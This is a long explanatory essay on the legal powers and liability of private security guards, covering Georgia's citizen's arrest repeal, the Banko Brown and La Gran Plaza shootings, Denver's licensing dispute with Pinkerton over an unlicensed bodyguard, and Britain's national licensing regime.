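Suppose a man is spray-painting the wall of an office building in Savannah. Before May 2021, a passer-by could have arrested him for committing an offence in her presence. Today she can call the police and film him, but she cannot detain him. The office manager may use reasonable force to stop the spraying but may not hold him afterwards, because the manager's power to detain covers only theft.

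A licensed guard on duty at the building may detain the man if his work requires it. If the same guard sees the same thing on his way home, he has only a passer-by's powers. The power to detain applies only while a guard is doing his job lawfully. A guard who works without a required licence is not acting "in conformance" with the licensing law, so he may lose the power to detain as well as face a penalty. Georgia departs from the usual rule that a licence gives a guard no extra power over strangers.

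The wording for guards is also the loosest in the Act. A shop assistant needs reasonable grounds to believe that a customer has stolen something, but the clause on guards specifies no offence or place and does not mention suspicion. Read literally, it could cover a licensed bodyguard who holds a persistent photographer on a public street because this seems necessary to protect his client. A court would probably read the clause more narrowly. The bill's title refers to detaining people "reasonably suspected" of certain crimes, which gives judges a basis for requiring suspicion, though legislators could have put that requirement in the clause.

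### For and against

The bill's sponsor, Bert Reeves, told a committee that "we do not want private citizens, untrained, playing police officer", as Capitol Beat reported. Bryan, for example, joined an armed chase of a stranger without knowing what the stranger was supposed to have done. A guard, by contrast, usually has instructions, an employer whom an injured person can sue, and a licence that a regulator can revoke. He also tends to work at a known site, where people can see who he is and why he is there.

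Training is a weaker reason for the guards' exception than it seems, since Gregory McMichael had spent a career in law enforcement and still chased a man he had no good reason to detain. The argument that the power to detain is confined to a particular place is sound for shops and restaurants, but the clause on guards does not limit them to any premises.

The main objection to the exception is that it gives guards and the public unequal powers. Before the repeal, a guard had the same power of arrest as the people he dealt with. Now a business can pay for someone who may detain its visitors, while they have no matching power over him. The guard serves his client, who may care more about protecting stock or keeping the place quiet than about the liberty of a teenager who looks out of place. The kind of suspicion that led to Arbery's death can also influence a guard deciding whom to stop.

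The repeal also means that a bystander who sees a driver knock down a cyclist and try to leave may no longer arrest the driver. Self-defence law applies only while there is still an attack to resist. It is hard to say how often the change matters, since most bystanders would call the police anyway.

On balance, the case for tying the power to a role is convincing for shops, where the Act requires reasonable grounds and names the offences. The case is much weaker for licensed guards. Requiring them to have reasonable grounds to suspect a specific crime would answer much of the objection and still let them do their work.

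### Other states

Georgia does not appear to have started a trend. Legislators in New York and South Carolina proposed repeals around the same time, but both states still had their citizen's arrest laws in 2025.

North Carolina took a different course in the 1970s. Its law forbids private persons to make arrests, except when helping an officer who asks for assistance. But anyone may detain a person if they have probable cause to believe that the person has committed, in their presence, a felony, a breach of the peace, or a crime involving physical injury, theft or damage to property. A guard has the same power as a passer-by, and neither may keep holding someone after establishing that no offence took place.

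## Force against thieves: guard shootings in San Francisco and Fort Worth

A guard who may lawfully stop a thief may use some force to do it, and the thief might fight back or run. Many American guards carry guns, so either response can end in death. In April 2023 a guard at a Walgreens pharmacy in San Francisco shot Banko Brown, who had tried to leave without paying, and the District Attorney declined to charge the guard. In October 2026 a guard at a Fort Worth shopping centre shot Deavyn Holt as he ran off with gold necklaces, and police charged the guard with murder two days later.

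### The ordinary tests

Many American states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, a model statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its self-defence rule, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, allows a person to use force when he believes it is immediately necessary to protect himself against someone else's unlawful force "on the present occasion".

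Force is necessary only if nothing milder would work. It must also be necessary now, so a guard may not hit a shoplifter for threatening to come back with others tomorrow. Force must also be proportionate to the threat, which matters most when the force is deadly. The Code allows deadly force only against death, serious bodily injury, kidnapping or rape, and the *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* has a similar limit. A person who knows he can retreat in complete safety must normally do so before using deadly force, but the Code generally doesn't require him to retreat from his place of work, so a guard usually need not retreat from the shop door where he works.

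Under the Code, the defence depends on what the person believed, but someone who was reckless or negligent in holding that belief can still be guilty of a crime that requires only recklessness or negligence. California and Texas simply require the belief to be reasonable. There, a reasonable mistake is a complete defence, even if the supposed attacker was harmless.

Section 3.05 extends these rules to defending other people. Broadly, a rescuer, such as a bodyguard protecting his client, may use the force that the person in danger could have used, if he believes he needs to intervene.

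The rules on property, in section 3.06, are tighter. According to a textbook summary, *§ 20.05 Model Penal Code*, a person may use non-deadly force to stop someone carrying goods away only if he believes that the taking is unlawful, that the goods are in his possession or that of someone he acts for, and that the force is immediately necessary. A shop guard acts for the shop, so he can use this rule. FindLaw's *The New Jersey Code of Criminal Justice 2C § 3-6* gives the usual position that nobody may use deadly force to defend personal property unless some other provision justifies it.

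The Model Penal Code makes a narrow exception for robbery, serious theft and a few other property crimes, but in practice the exception protects people more than goods. The thief must have used or threatened deadly force, or stopping the crime with milder force must expose someone present to a substantial danger of serious injury. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306* says the state's self-defence rules would cover both situations anyway.

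A guard acting alone also may not shoot a thief to stop him from escaping. Section 3.07 allows only people with a peace officer's authority, and those helping them, to use deadly force in making an arrest, and it sets further conditions about the danger the suspect poses.

The thief's right to resist is limited too. Under section 3.04, he may not use force against someone he knows is defending property under a claim of right, unless he believes he must do so to avoid death or serious injury. If a guard grabs a shoplifter's sleeve, the shoplifter may not punch the guard to get free, but he may fight back if the guard starts to strangle him.

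English law has a single test of reasonable force. Under section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, a court judges the force against the circumstances as the defendant honestly believed them to be, and disproportionate force is not reasonable. Householders defending themselves in their homes get more latitude than guards in shops. The Act has no separate rule against killing to protect property, but a jury would be very unlikely to think a death proportionate to the loss of some stock.

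### Banko Brown

Brown was a 24-year-old transgender man and community organiser who, according to friends, had struggled with unstable housing for more than a decade. The guard, Michael Earl-Wayne Anthony, worked for Kingdom Group Protective Services, a contractor that supplied guards to Walgreens. On the evening of 27 April 2023 he was guarding the Market Street store alone because the other guard had gone on a break.

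A ceiling camera recorded the whole encounter without sound, according to Mission Local (2023), which annotated the footage. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Declination of Charges Report into the Death of Banko Brown* (2023) describes the footage almost frame by frame. Brown takes items from the shelves and walks towards the exit. Anthony stands with his hand out, palm up, as if asking for something. Brown keeps walking and shoves him. They push each other, and Anthony swings his arm at Brown several times before getting hold of him. Good Morning America described the same moment more bluntly, saying the guard punched Brown repeatedly.

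Anthony held Brown from behind for 15 to 20 seconds and, after they fell, lay on top of him for about as long. He got up slowly, stepped away, drew his gun and pointed it at the floor in front of his own feet. Brown picked up his bag and headed for the door. On his way out he turned and made what the office called a lunging motion towards Anthony, who raised the gun and shot him once in the chest about a second later. Brown died in hospital that night. Police found store goods in his bag but no knife.

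Anthony told homicide detectives that Brown had repeatedly threatened to stab him during the struggle. He had seen no weapon, but he had not been able to search Brown. He said he fired because he thought Brown was coming back to attack him, and that he realised only afterwards that Brown had moved forward to spit.

### Why the District Attorney did not charge

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins released the footage and a 25-page report on 15 May 2023. Her office reasoned that Brown had turned a theft into a robbery by pushing past Anthony with the bag. In California, robbery means taking property from a person by force or fear, and a shop's employee can be the victim even though he does not own the goods. A robbery continues until the robber reaches a place of temporary safety, so by this reasoning it was still going on when Brown turned round at the door.

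The office then applied California's test for self-defence. Anthony had to reasonably believe that he was in imminent danger of death or great bodily injury and that he needed to use deadly force immediately. He could use no more force than was reasonably necessary, but he did not have to retreat. At a trial, prosecutors would have had to disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt. Jenkins told an interviewer, in FOX 29's *DA declines to prosecute Walgreens security guard for deadly shooting*, that she had nothing to overcome what Anthony had told the police.

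The office found Anthony's fear honest because he described it consistently and nothing contradicted it. It found the fear reasonable because of the threats, the struggle and the sudden turn. One witness, about 25 feet away, thought Brown had squared up as if to fight, and another saw him lunge. The office reasoned that Anthony, with a second to decide, did not have to wait to find out what Brown meant to do.

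This is a fair account of why a conviction would have been hard to get, but it is less convincing as support for the report's conclusion that the shooting was lawful. The evidence that Brown threatened to stab anyone comes from Anthony. The nearer witness heard Brown swear at Anthony and offer to fight "one on one" if Anthony let go, which suggests fists more than a knife, and her account in the report does not mention stabbing. The other witness saw only the last few seconds and remembered Anthony drawing the gun after Brown spat, but the video shows it already in Anthony's hand. A third man told reporters that Anthony had muttered that he was tired of this before going out and shooting, but the man's own video began after the shot and so did not support his account.

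The office also relied on a presumption that a person caught up in a robbery reasonably fears death or great bodily injury. This presumption is broader than the standard jury instruction printed in the same report, which covers robbery only when the person reasonably believed he would suffer such harm. Under that instruction, a shove at a shop door could make Brown guilty of robbery, but it would not settle whether Anthony could lawfully shoot him.

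Lawyers for Brown's family told HuffPost that Anthony was the aggressor. California law generally denies self-defence to someone who starts a fight, unless they genuinely stop fighting and make that clear. Anthony had let Brown get up and had backed away, so prosecutors would have struggled with this argument even if a jury accepted that he threw the first real blows. They would have had a better argument that the shooting was disproportionate, because Brown had shown no weapon in nearly a minute of wrestling and had been on his way out with the bag. Whether a reasonable person would have fired at that point is a question for a jury, and another prosecutor might have taken the case to trial.

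San Francisco's Board of Supervisors asked the state Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to review the decision. According to KTVU's *Death of Banko Brown*, he found that Jenkins's office had not abused its discretion. That standard is lenient, since a reviewer who would have decided differently can still find no abuse. Bonta also concluded that Anthony should not face charges.

### The instruction to go "hands-on"

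The criminal inquiry focused more on Anthony's state of mind at the door than on why he was wrestling with a shoplifter. He was doing so partly because of his instructions.

Kingdom Group sent its guards their orders through a news feed and sometimes changed them daily. It had changed its policy on stolen goods shortly before the shooting, and on 27 April guards were to carry out "hands-on" recovery. They had to try to recover hidden goods once it was clear that the person who had hidden them meant to leave without paying. Anthony told detectives that he would lose his job if he didn't. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office attributed the policy to the security firm and did not suggest that Walgreens had dictated it.

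An order like this can change the legal position of everyone involved. If a guard only has to watch, take a description and call the police, the thief leaves with the goods and the crime remains a theft. But suppose the guard must recover the goods. He stands in the doorway, and the thief can either hand over the bag or push past him. If the thief pushes, he commits robbery. The guard grabs him, which California law lets shop staff do with reasonable non-deadly force, and the thief struggles or makes a threat. The guard now has grounds for fear that he would not have had if he had stayed by the tills. If the guard is armed, he also has to worry about the thief reaching for his gun.

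The guard may be acting lawfully at each step, and by the end he may even be entitled to shoot. Firing to protect himself does not break the rule against using deadly force to protect property, but he was in danger only because his employer had sent him to fight over a bag of goods that no one would have thought worth a life.

Anthony's instructions did not make the shooting inevitable. Brown chose to shove him, and Anthony said that earlier thieves had given goods back when he asked. He had also put up with spitting and threats for a year in that job without using force. A shop that never tries to stop thieves may invite more theft, and its other staff may feel less safe. But a firm that wants its guards to physically take back goods can at least forbid them to do so alone, and decide whether those guards should carry guns.

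A civil court can examine the choices that led to the shooting more easily than a prosecutor considering a murder charge. Brown's family filed a wrongful death suit, which has a lower standard of proof than a criminal charge. In *Hayes v. County of San Diego* (2013), a police shooting case, the California Supreme Court held that a jury considering negligence may consider an officer's tactics before he fired. The same approach would probably let a jury consider a private guard's decision to grapple with a shoplifter, and his firm's decision to tell him to.

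KTVU reported that Anthony received a $1,500 fine for violations related to the shooting and that Walgreens cut ties with his employer, Kingdom Group.

### La Gran Plaza

The second shooting took place at La Gran Plaza, a shopping centre in Fort Worth, on Wednesday 14 October 2026. IDEX Online's *Security Guard Charged with Murder after Jewelry Theft Shooting* gives the fullest account, drawing on the arrest warrant. Holt, 24, allegedly smashed the glass of a jewellery kiosk with a hammer, took a panel of gold necklaces and ran for an exit. The guard, Tyron Henton, 31, fired three times inside the building, chased him out and fired twice more. Holt kept running across the car park, then collapsed and died despite attempts to revive him.

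Henton told investigators that he heard breaking glass, saw Holt running with a hammer, and thought Holt was a threat as Holt ran past a child. According to the warrant, surveillance footage showed that Holt did not threaten anyone with the hammer as he fled, and Henton could not describe an imminent threat to himself or anyone else. Henton also said that when he opened fire, he did not believe Holt had stolen anything.

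Police arrested Henton on 16 October. Three days later, Boyer and DeLatte (2026) reported in *Fort Worth mall security guard’s deadly force was unjustified, police say* that police believed Holt had posed no imminent threat. The charge against Henton is not a conviction. The details below rely on a warrant, which gives the police side of the case, and Henton may dispute its account of what he said.

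In most states, the lack of an imminent threat would nearly be enough to show that a shooting was illegal. Texas, however, sometimes allows deadly force to protect property when nobody is in danger.

### Deadly force for property in Texas

Section 9.41 of the Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* allows ordinary force to stop someone interfering with property, or to recover it immediately or in fresh pursuit. Section 9.42 allows deadly force if a person could have used ordinary force under section 9.41 and reasonably believes deadly force is immediately necessary to prevent arson, burglary, robbery, aggravated robbery, or theft or criminal mischief at night. Under the same conditions, it also allows deadly force to stop someone fleeing straight after burglary, robbery, aggravated robbery or theft at night from escaping with the property.

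The person must also reasonably believe either that he cannot protect or recover the property by any other means, or that using less force would expose him or someone else to a substantial risk of death or serious injury. The first alternative differs from the Model Penal Code because it does not require any danger to a person.

The necklaces did not belong to Henton, so he would also need **section 9.43**, which covers protecting other people's property. It applies if he reasonably believed that he was seeing a theft or criminal mischief, that the owner had asked him to protect the property, or that he had a legal duty to do so. Criminal mischief broadly means deliberate damage, so the sound of breaking glass may be enough. A guard's contract might also help, but a contract to guard a shopping centre does not necessarily make him responsible for every kiosk in it.

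The timing seems to favour Henton. Holt was running away with the goods moments after taking them, which fits both "fresh pursuit" in section 9.41 and fleeing "immediately after" a theft in section 9.42. Marocco (2026), in *Fort Worth La Gran Plaza shooting*, placed the shooting on Wednesday night. Chapter 9 does not define "nighttime", so lawyers could argue over an incident around sunset, but Henton would at least have a case that this was a theft at night.

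If it was not, he would need a different crime from the list. Burglary fits poorly because, for a building like this one, Texas requires entry to a part not open to the public. Robbery is more plausible. It can include a theft in which the thief knowingly puts someone in fear of imminent injury, and a man swinging a hammer beside a jewellery seller might do that. The footage described in the warrant covers the man's flight, but a jury would also want to know what happened at the kiosk.

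The condition about other means is open to argument. Police might have traced Holt from the cameras, but he could have pawned the necklaces or had them melted down by then. Henton could also argue that tackling a man with a hammer would have been dangerous. The Code justifies deadly force only "when and to the degree" that it is immediately necessary, so a jury might find the first of the five shots justified but not the last.

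The biggest obstacle is what Henton reportedly said about the theft. Section 9.42 depends on what the shooter reasonably believed. If Henton did not think Holt had taken anything, he could not have believed that he had to shoot to stop Holt escaping with stolen property. He might have believed that Holt had committed criminal mischief by smashing the glass, and that belief is enough for section 9.43. But for criminal mischief, section 9.42 allows deadly force only to prevent the crime, not against someone running away after it.

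The theft apparently happened, but this probably does not help him because he did not believe that it had. *R v Self* involved the reverse problem, a belief in a theft that had not happened.

The remaining possible justification is protection of the child. Section 9.33 lets a person use deadly force to defend someone else, on much the same terms as he could defend himself, if he reasonably believes he must step in immediately. A man running past a child with a hammer in his hand could look alarming for an instant, but the two shots fired outside, as Henton chased Holt, are much harder to explain as protecting the child. The Code's rule on arrests doesn't supply a justification either. For a private person to use deadly force, it requires a crime involving deadly force or a substantial risk that the suspect will kill or seriously injure someone if the arrest is delayed.

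Under Section 9.05, someone who is justified in firing at a thief in a shopping centre still has no justification for recklessly hitting an innocent bystander.

If Henton had instead watched Holt take the necklaces after dark, shouted at him to stop and fired once as he reached the door, he might have had a good defence in Texas. In New Jersey the same shot would be a crime unless Holt had put someone in danger. *H.B. No. 3553* (Spiller, 2025), a Texas bill, would have widened this difference by removing the words "during the nighttime" from section 9.42, so that it covered theft at any hour. The nighttime limit was still in the Code in August 2026.

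It is hard to see why the hour should matter so much. At night there may be fewer witnesses, and a homeowner may not be able to tell whether an intruder is armed, but these concerns apply less to a lit shopping centre with customers and cameras. The better argument for the Texas rule is that the law should not force an owner to stand by while someone takes his livelihood. That argument is weaker for a guard, who loses nothing himself and is protecting goods that a business can insure.

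### Judging a shooting afterwards

Self-defence law lets the guard decide whether to use force and has others judge that decision later. There are good reasons for this, because no legislator can list every threat in advance and a guard who has to be certain before he acts may be killed first. The Fort Worth charge also shows that officials can act quickly when a guard's account does not match the evidence.

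But the later judgment depends heavily on what the guard says, especially when the other person is dead. Anthony spoke to detectives for nearly three hours in the middle of the night and explained his fear in detail. Police said Henton could not explain his. The difference may reflect what happened, and in Fort Worth the video supports the police. Still, a test based on belief favors a guard who knows which beliefs matter, and a silent recording cannot show whether a dead man made a verbal threat.

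The threat of punishment can deter only someone who has time to think about it, and Anthony had about a second. His employer had days or weeks to decide how guards should recover goods, whether they should work alone and when they could draw a gun, but nobody considers charging a firm with murder over its instructions to staff. If firms expected to pay for shootings their instructions helped cause, they would have a reason to write better instructions. In Texas they may not have to pay. Section 9.06 of the Penal Code does not affect civil remedies, but a separate statute gives a person whose force was justified under chapter 9 immunity from being sued for the injury or death.

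A state can also set rules for guards before anyone gets hurt, as California did shortly before Brown's death. The *Powers to Arrest and Appropriate Use of Force Training Manual* (2023), from the state's guard regulator, the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services, sets out the laws in force from January 2023. Applicants for a guard registration must take a course of about eight hours on arrest and the use of force. It includes practice in deciding whether to shoot and in using time, distance and cover to calm a situation. Guards must also learn about their duty to intercede and their employer's liability. Most new guards need a further 32 hours of training in their first six months.

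This kind of training focuses on the minute before a shooting, when a guard can still let someone leave. It will do less good if his employer can tell him that morning to physically take back stolen goods, and he believes he will lose his job if he refuses.

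## Licensing: the unlicensed bodyguard in Denver, and Britain's national regulator

California can require training before a guard starts work because the state registers guards individually. Colorado has no state licence for guards, as CBS News' *Denver District Judge Overturns Decision To Revoke Pinkerton Security's License* noted. It leaves licensing to its cities, and Denver requires a licence. On 10 October 2020, an unlicensed bodyguard protecting a television producer shot a man dead in Denver. The city then tried to revoke the licence of Pinkerton, the international security company that had arranged the job, but lost in court in 2022 because of the words "his or her".

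A licensing authority can check a guard before he starts work, refuse him, and later stop him working without having to prove a crime. But it can do this only to the people and firms the licensing law covers, and the arguments in Denver and Britain have mostly been about who is covered.

### From 9News to Matthew Dolloff

The Denver television station 9News planned to cover a pro-police rally in Civic Center Park and a counter-demonstration on the same day. Such groups had clashed before, so on 8 October the station asked Pinkerton Consulting & Investigations to protect its crews. Pinkerton uses its own staff for some jobs and passes others to local firms. According to Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2022), it passed this one to Isborn Security Services under a standing agreement. Isborn gave the work to Matthew Dolloff, an independent contractor.

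Denver required a security guard to hold a licence and work for a licensed security employer, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver clarifies security guard license requirements after Matthew Dolloff shooting*. Pinkerton's agreement with Isborn required Isborn to use licensed employees. Dolloff had no licence and was not an employee, but the court accepted that Pinkerton knew neither fact.

In *Wright v. Tegna Inc*, the Colorado appeals judge Taubman (2024) recorded that Dolloff had done 39 jobs for Isborn, 33 of them for Pinkerton, mainly as crowd control or a roving guard. For the rally, Pinkerton had emailed Isborn to ask for an armed guard in clothes "casual to blend in". No one gave the court 9News's request to Pinkerton, so it is unclear whether the station wanted an armed guard. According to Westword, 9News says it did not know that Dolloff was armed.

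The station relied on a famous security company, which relied on a local firm's promise to follow the law. Each appeared to have good reason to rely on the next, but a promise to use licensed guards is easy to make, and somebody still has to ask the guard for his licence.

### The shooting and the murder charge

Dolloff spent the day beside a 9News producer, Zachary Newman. Both men wore ordinary clothes, with nothing to identify their jobs. As people were leaving the rally, Lee Keltner, 49, got into an argument with another man and took out pepper spray. Newman filmed them on his phone. Keltner told him to stop and reached for the phone, and Dolloff stepped between them. Keltner slapped Dolloff and sprayed him, and Dolloff shot and killed Keltner. According to the arrest affidavit, as summarised in Denver7's *Judge dismisses case against unlicensed security guard who shot and killed man*,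 Dolloff drew the gun as Keltner began to spray.

Prosecutors charged Dolloff with second-degree murder but dropped the charge in March 2022. They had concluded that they could not disprove his right to use deadly force in defence of himself and others, according to CBS News' *Prosecutors Formally Drop Charges Against Matthew Dolloff In 2020 Shooting Death*. District Attorney Beth McCann called Keltner the initial aggressor and said that Dolloff had no duty to retreat, but that she disagreed with his decision to fire.

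The bodyguard's lack of a licence did not determine whether the shooting was murder. Anyone can claim self-defence, and a licence would not have made an unjustified shot lawful. In Georgia, by contrast, a guard's power to detain someone can depend on whether he is licensed.

The licensing requirement should have kept Dolloff away. If Isborn or Pinkerton had checked whether he had a licence, one of them would have had to send someone else. Keltner might still have been killed, because a licensed, armed guard could have faced the same slap and spray and might also have fired.

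### The case against Pinkerton

In November 2020 Denver's licensing department ordered Pinkerton to show why it should not lose its licence. The city's code made it unlawful for a security employer to permit or direct an unlicensed person to do security work. Isborn had done this, and it later agreed to surrender its licence and not to seek another for five years.

Pinkerton's responsibility was harder to establish because it had not hired Dolloff. The city relied on section 32-30(b) of the code. Under that section, any act or omission by a licensee's employee, agent or independent contractor in the course of "his or her employment, agency, or contract" counted as the licensee's own when the city was considering a penalty. Isborn was Pinkerton's contractor, so on the city's reading, Isborn's breach was also Pinkerton's.

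On 4 December 2020 Pinkerton and the City Attorney's office signed a settlement. Ashley Kilroy, the director of the licensing department, rejected it and ordered a hearing. The hearing officer found Pinkerton responsible for Isborn's conduct and, in February 2021, recommended suspending its licence for six months. Kilroy accepted the finding but thought the penalty too light. On 7 June 2021 she revoked the licence indefinitely.

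Pinkerton asked the Denver District Court to review the decision on five grounds. It argued that section 32-30(b) did not make it responsible for Isborn. It also argued that the city had applied strict liability (liability without fault), although the code referred to violations committed knowingly or "without the exercise of due care". Its other objections were that Kilroy had used evidence from outside the record, that the city had not given it fair notice of the theory against it, and that the code let the department choose any penalty regardless of how serious the violation was.

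Judge David Goldberg decided the case exactly a year after the revocation. He set the revocation aside on the first ground and did not rule on the other four.

### "His or her"

Under the code's general rule for reading pronouns, words "importing the masculine" also covered women, firms and corporations. Section 32-30(b) would therefore have covered a contractor that was a company if it had said "his employment, agency, or contract" instead of "his or her".

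Goldberg reasoned that "his" already included women under the general rule, so "or her" would add nothing if the rule applied. Courts try to read a law so that every word has an effect. He concluded that the rule did not apply to this phrase and that "his or her" meant human beings only. A licensee could therefore be penalized because of a contractor only if that contractor was a person rather than a company.

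The city pointed out that the code defined "person" to include companies. Goldberg agreed, but the section did not use that word, and he would not add it. He said the council could have written "his" alone or "the Person's employment".

The city also warned that his reading would produce an absurd result, because businesses could escape liability by subcontracting. Goldberg answered that the words were unambiguous, that a court may not use public policy to depart from them, and that any effect on the community was a matter for the City Council.

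His reasoning is careful, but it is hard to believe that the council meant to exempt companies. People who write "his or her" are nearly always trying to include women. Exempting companies would be especially strange in a sentence that mentions independent contractors, since so many contractors are companies.

Pinkerton also has arguments beyond the pronoun. The city took away its right to trade because of another firm's breach, which Pinkerton did not know about and which its contract prohibited. It is fair to expect a regulator to have a clear rule if it punishes one business for another's conduct. The city might also have had a better case if it had concentrated on Pinkerton's own carelessness. A finding that the company should have checked Dolloff at some point during 33 jobs would have rested less on section 32-30(b), though the city would still have had to show that Pinkerton itself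 permitted him to work.

To illustrate the city's warning, suppose a security firm sends an unlicensed man to guard a warehouse. It has broken the code and may lose its licence. A second firm gets the same order and passes it to a small subcontractor, which sends the same man. The subcontractor may lose its licence, but the second firm keeps its own and can give the next order to a different subcontractor. On Goldberg's reading, the larger firm reduces its own risk by adding a company to the chain, even though this makes it less likely that anybody at the top knows who the guard is.

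The ruling had limited practical effect because Pinkerton's disputed licence had expired a few days after the shooting. Westword's *Pinkerton Applying for Armed Security License in Denver Again* reported that the company applied for a new one in December 2022, asking for its guards to be allowed to carry pistols, Tasers, batons and pepper spray.

After the judgment, the city said it was reviewing its next steps, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver judge overturns revocation of Pinkerton's security employer license*. The city eventually granted the new licence, and the newspaper's *After fatal shooting, long legal battle, security company Pinkerton can operate* reported that the dispute ended with Goldberg's decision.

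Other legislators can avoid the problem by adding a few words. A Boston ordinance on training unarmed guards (City of Boston, 2026) defines "employ" to cover guards whom a business hires "directly or indirectly", including through a contractor or subcontractor.

### Suing the firms and the client

Civil suits were another way to hold the firms responsible. Steven Wright, a friend of Keltner's who had been standing near him, sued Dolloff, Isborn, Pinkerton and 9News in 2022 for negligently causing him emotional distress. Dolloff did not respond, so the trial judge, Gary Kramer, entered a default judgment against him, according to Colorado Politics' *Appeals court permits claim to proceed against 9News for security guard shooting* (2024).

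Kramer refused to dismiss the claims against the two security firms. If Wright could prove what he alleged, Isborn had negligently supplied an unlicensed man who had an unauthorised gun to a rally where people expected violence. Pinkerton had its own duty to take care in hiring and supervising him. Its subcontract had protected it from the regulator but was not enough to get the claims against it dismissed at this stage.

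9News asked for early dismissal under a Colorado statute that protects people sued over speech on public issues, which includes newsgathering, so the courts had to decide only whether Wright had a reasonable likelihood of winning. The Court of Appeals gave a split answer in June 2024.

Wright's claim that 9News had been negligent in hiring and supervising Dolloff failed. The station had gone to Pinkerton because it did not know how to choose guards, and it had no way of spotting that this one was unqualified. It also did not control how he worked. Newman may have decided where the two men walked, but he did not tell Dolloff when to step in or what to do, which the judges confirmed by watching the video themselves.

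His other claim was that 9News was vicariously liable for Dolloff's negligence. An employer can be liable in this way for its employees, but someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't. Colorado makes an exception for inherently dangerous work, which Taubman set out in four parts:

- the activity, or the circumstances in which the contractor is to carry it out, must present a special danger to others;
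- the danger must differ in kind from the ordinary risks people face in the community;
- the hirer must have known of it, or ought to have known;
- the injury must not result from "collateral negligence", which broadly means that the contractor departed from the normal way of doing the job in a manner the hirer could not have expected.

The court found enough on all four points for the claim to go ahead. It considered that the guard was armed, that the rally was between hostile groups, and that 9News had wanted protection because it saw a "potential for violence". It did not hold that guarding is always inherently dangerous. Taubman thought it was at least a close question whether the shooting departed from the normal way of guarding someone.

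This puts a cautious client in an awkward position. A station that hires a guard because it sees danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger. It could avoid having to answer for a guard by sending its producer out alone. Still, the people most at risk from an armed guard in a crowd are strangers who had no say in hiring him. The client brought him there and can insure against the risk, so it is reasonable to ask the client to bear part of it.

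In *Wright v. TEGNA Inc* (2024), the Colorado Court of Appeals let Wright's claim continue but did not find 9News liable. The court modified its opinion on rehearing on 18 July. Keltner's sister had said in 2022 that the family planned to sue Dolloff, 9News, Pinkerton and the city.

Courts elsewhere have allowed claims against clients and firms on other grounds. In Indiana, Jeremiah Sedam, a guard at a CVS pharmacy, attacked Adrian Cardenas. CVS had obtained the guard through two other companies and won in the trial court. The Indiana Court of Appeals reversed in January 2025 because CVS's service agreement gave it detailed control over how guards did their work, which could make Sedam its employee for this purpose. One judge dissented, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Opinions January 13, 2025* (2025). The majority opinion in *Adrian Cardenas v. Hook-SupeRx, L.L.C*, by Mathias (2025),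 addressed what a reasonable fact-finder could conclude, so it was not a final finding against CVS.

In April 2025, a Michigan court held that a guard's employer was not automatically liable when he shot the plaintiffs, because he had been acting outside the scope of his job. But the court let the plaintiffs continue with their claim that the employer had been negligent in hiring, training or supervising him, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *King v. Greenfield Joy, Inc* (2025).

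Together, the Colorado and Indiana decisions have mixed implications for clients. A court may treat a shop as the guards' employer if the shop writes them detailed instructions, and 9News escaped one claim partly because it had left everything to Pinkerton. Yet a shop that gives no instructions has less chance of preventing the kind of fight that killed Banko Brown. A careful client would probably do best to ask for the guard's name and licence, which takes a minute and hardly amounts to controlling how he works.

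### Britain's national regulator

Britain licenses security guards nationally rather than city by city. The Private Security Industry Act 2001 created the Security Industry Authority, which now covers the whole United Kingdom, and made it a crime to do certain kinds of security work without a licence from the Authority. This work includes guarding premises and property, carrying cash, monitoring public-space CCTV, and close protection, which the Act describes as guarding people against assault or against injury from other people's unlawful conduct.

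Most of these activities require a licence only when someone does them under a contract to supply services. A self-employed bodyguard needs a licence, and so does one supplied by an agency. Dolloff would have needed one in either case. But a bodyguard on a family's own payroll can protect them without a licence, as can a guard whom a shop employs directly.

An applicant must be at least 18, prove his identity and right to work, and pass a criminal record check. A conviction does not always rule him out, since the Authority considers how serious the offence was and how long ago the sentence ended. He must also pass an approved course. The close protection course is much longer than the one for door staff and covers assessing threats, planning routes, checking venues in advance, handling conflict, and physical intervention.

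The licence does not allow a bodyguard to carry a gun. Great Britain has banned almost all private handguns since 1997, so a private bodyguard there cannot normally carry one lawfully. A British bodyguard in Dolloff's position might also have misjudged the confrontation, but probably would not have had a pistol.

The 2001 Act also deals with the chain of contracts better than Denver's code did. Under section 5, anyone who provides security services to someone else commits an offence if an unlicensed individual does any part of the licensable work, regardless of who hired that individual. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In the Denver case, Isborn supplied the guard to Pinkerton, and Pinkerton supplied him to 9News, so both would have faced the charge under the Act. The station would not have, because it only bought the security.

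A firm has a defence if it can show that it did not know, and had no reasonable grounds to suspect, that the guard was unlicensed, or that it took all reasonable steps to prevent unlicensed work. Pinkerton could have pointed to the promise in its agreement with Isborn. Prosecutors could have replied that a company that had used a man 33 times had plenty of chances to look him up, which is easy in Britain because the Authority publishes a register of licence holders. Arguing about whether a firm was careful enough is more sensible than arguing about pronouns, because this approach puts some responsibility on every firm in the chain without punishing one that was properly careful.

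However, the Act does not require security firms to have a licence. Their directors and managers generally need personal licences, and a firm can join a voluntary scheme for approved contractors. But the Authority cannot close a bad firm by revoking its licence, which is what Denver tried to do with Pinkerton. This gap attracted little public attention until the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing.

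### What the Manchester Arena Inquiry found

On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi detonated a bomb in the City Room, a foyer outside the Manchester Arena, as a concert was ending, killing 22 people. Sir John Saunders, a retired judge, chaired the public inquiry. His first report, in June 2021, examined security at the venue. SMG ran the Arena, employed its camera operators, and hired another company, Showsec, to supply stewards and guards.

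Abedi waited on a raised part of the foyer that the cameras did not cover. About 15 minutes before the explosion, Christopher Wild, who was waiting to collect his daughter, became worried about the man with the large rucksack. He spoke to Abedi and then told a 19-year-old Showsec steward, Mohammed Agha. Agha had no radio and thought he could not leave the door he was watching. Some minutes later he passed the concern to a colleague, Kyle Lawler, who was 18. Lawler said he tried to radio the control room but could not get through. He also said he had been afraid of being called a racist if he was wrong.

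Saunders held SMG, Showsec and the British Transport Police mainly responsible for missing opportunities to stop Abedi or reduce the harm. He criticised the two young men's response to Wild's warning, but he also found that nobody had properly checked the raised area before the crowd came out, and that the companies had left the blind spot in the camera coverage. He thought Abedi would probably still have set off the bomb if challenged, but that fewer people would probably have died.

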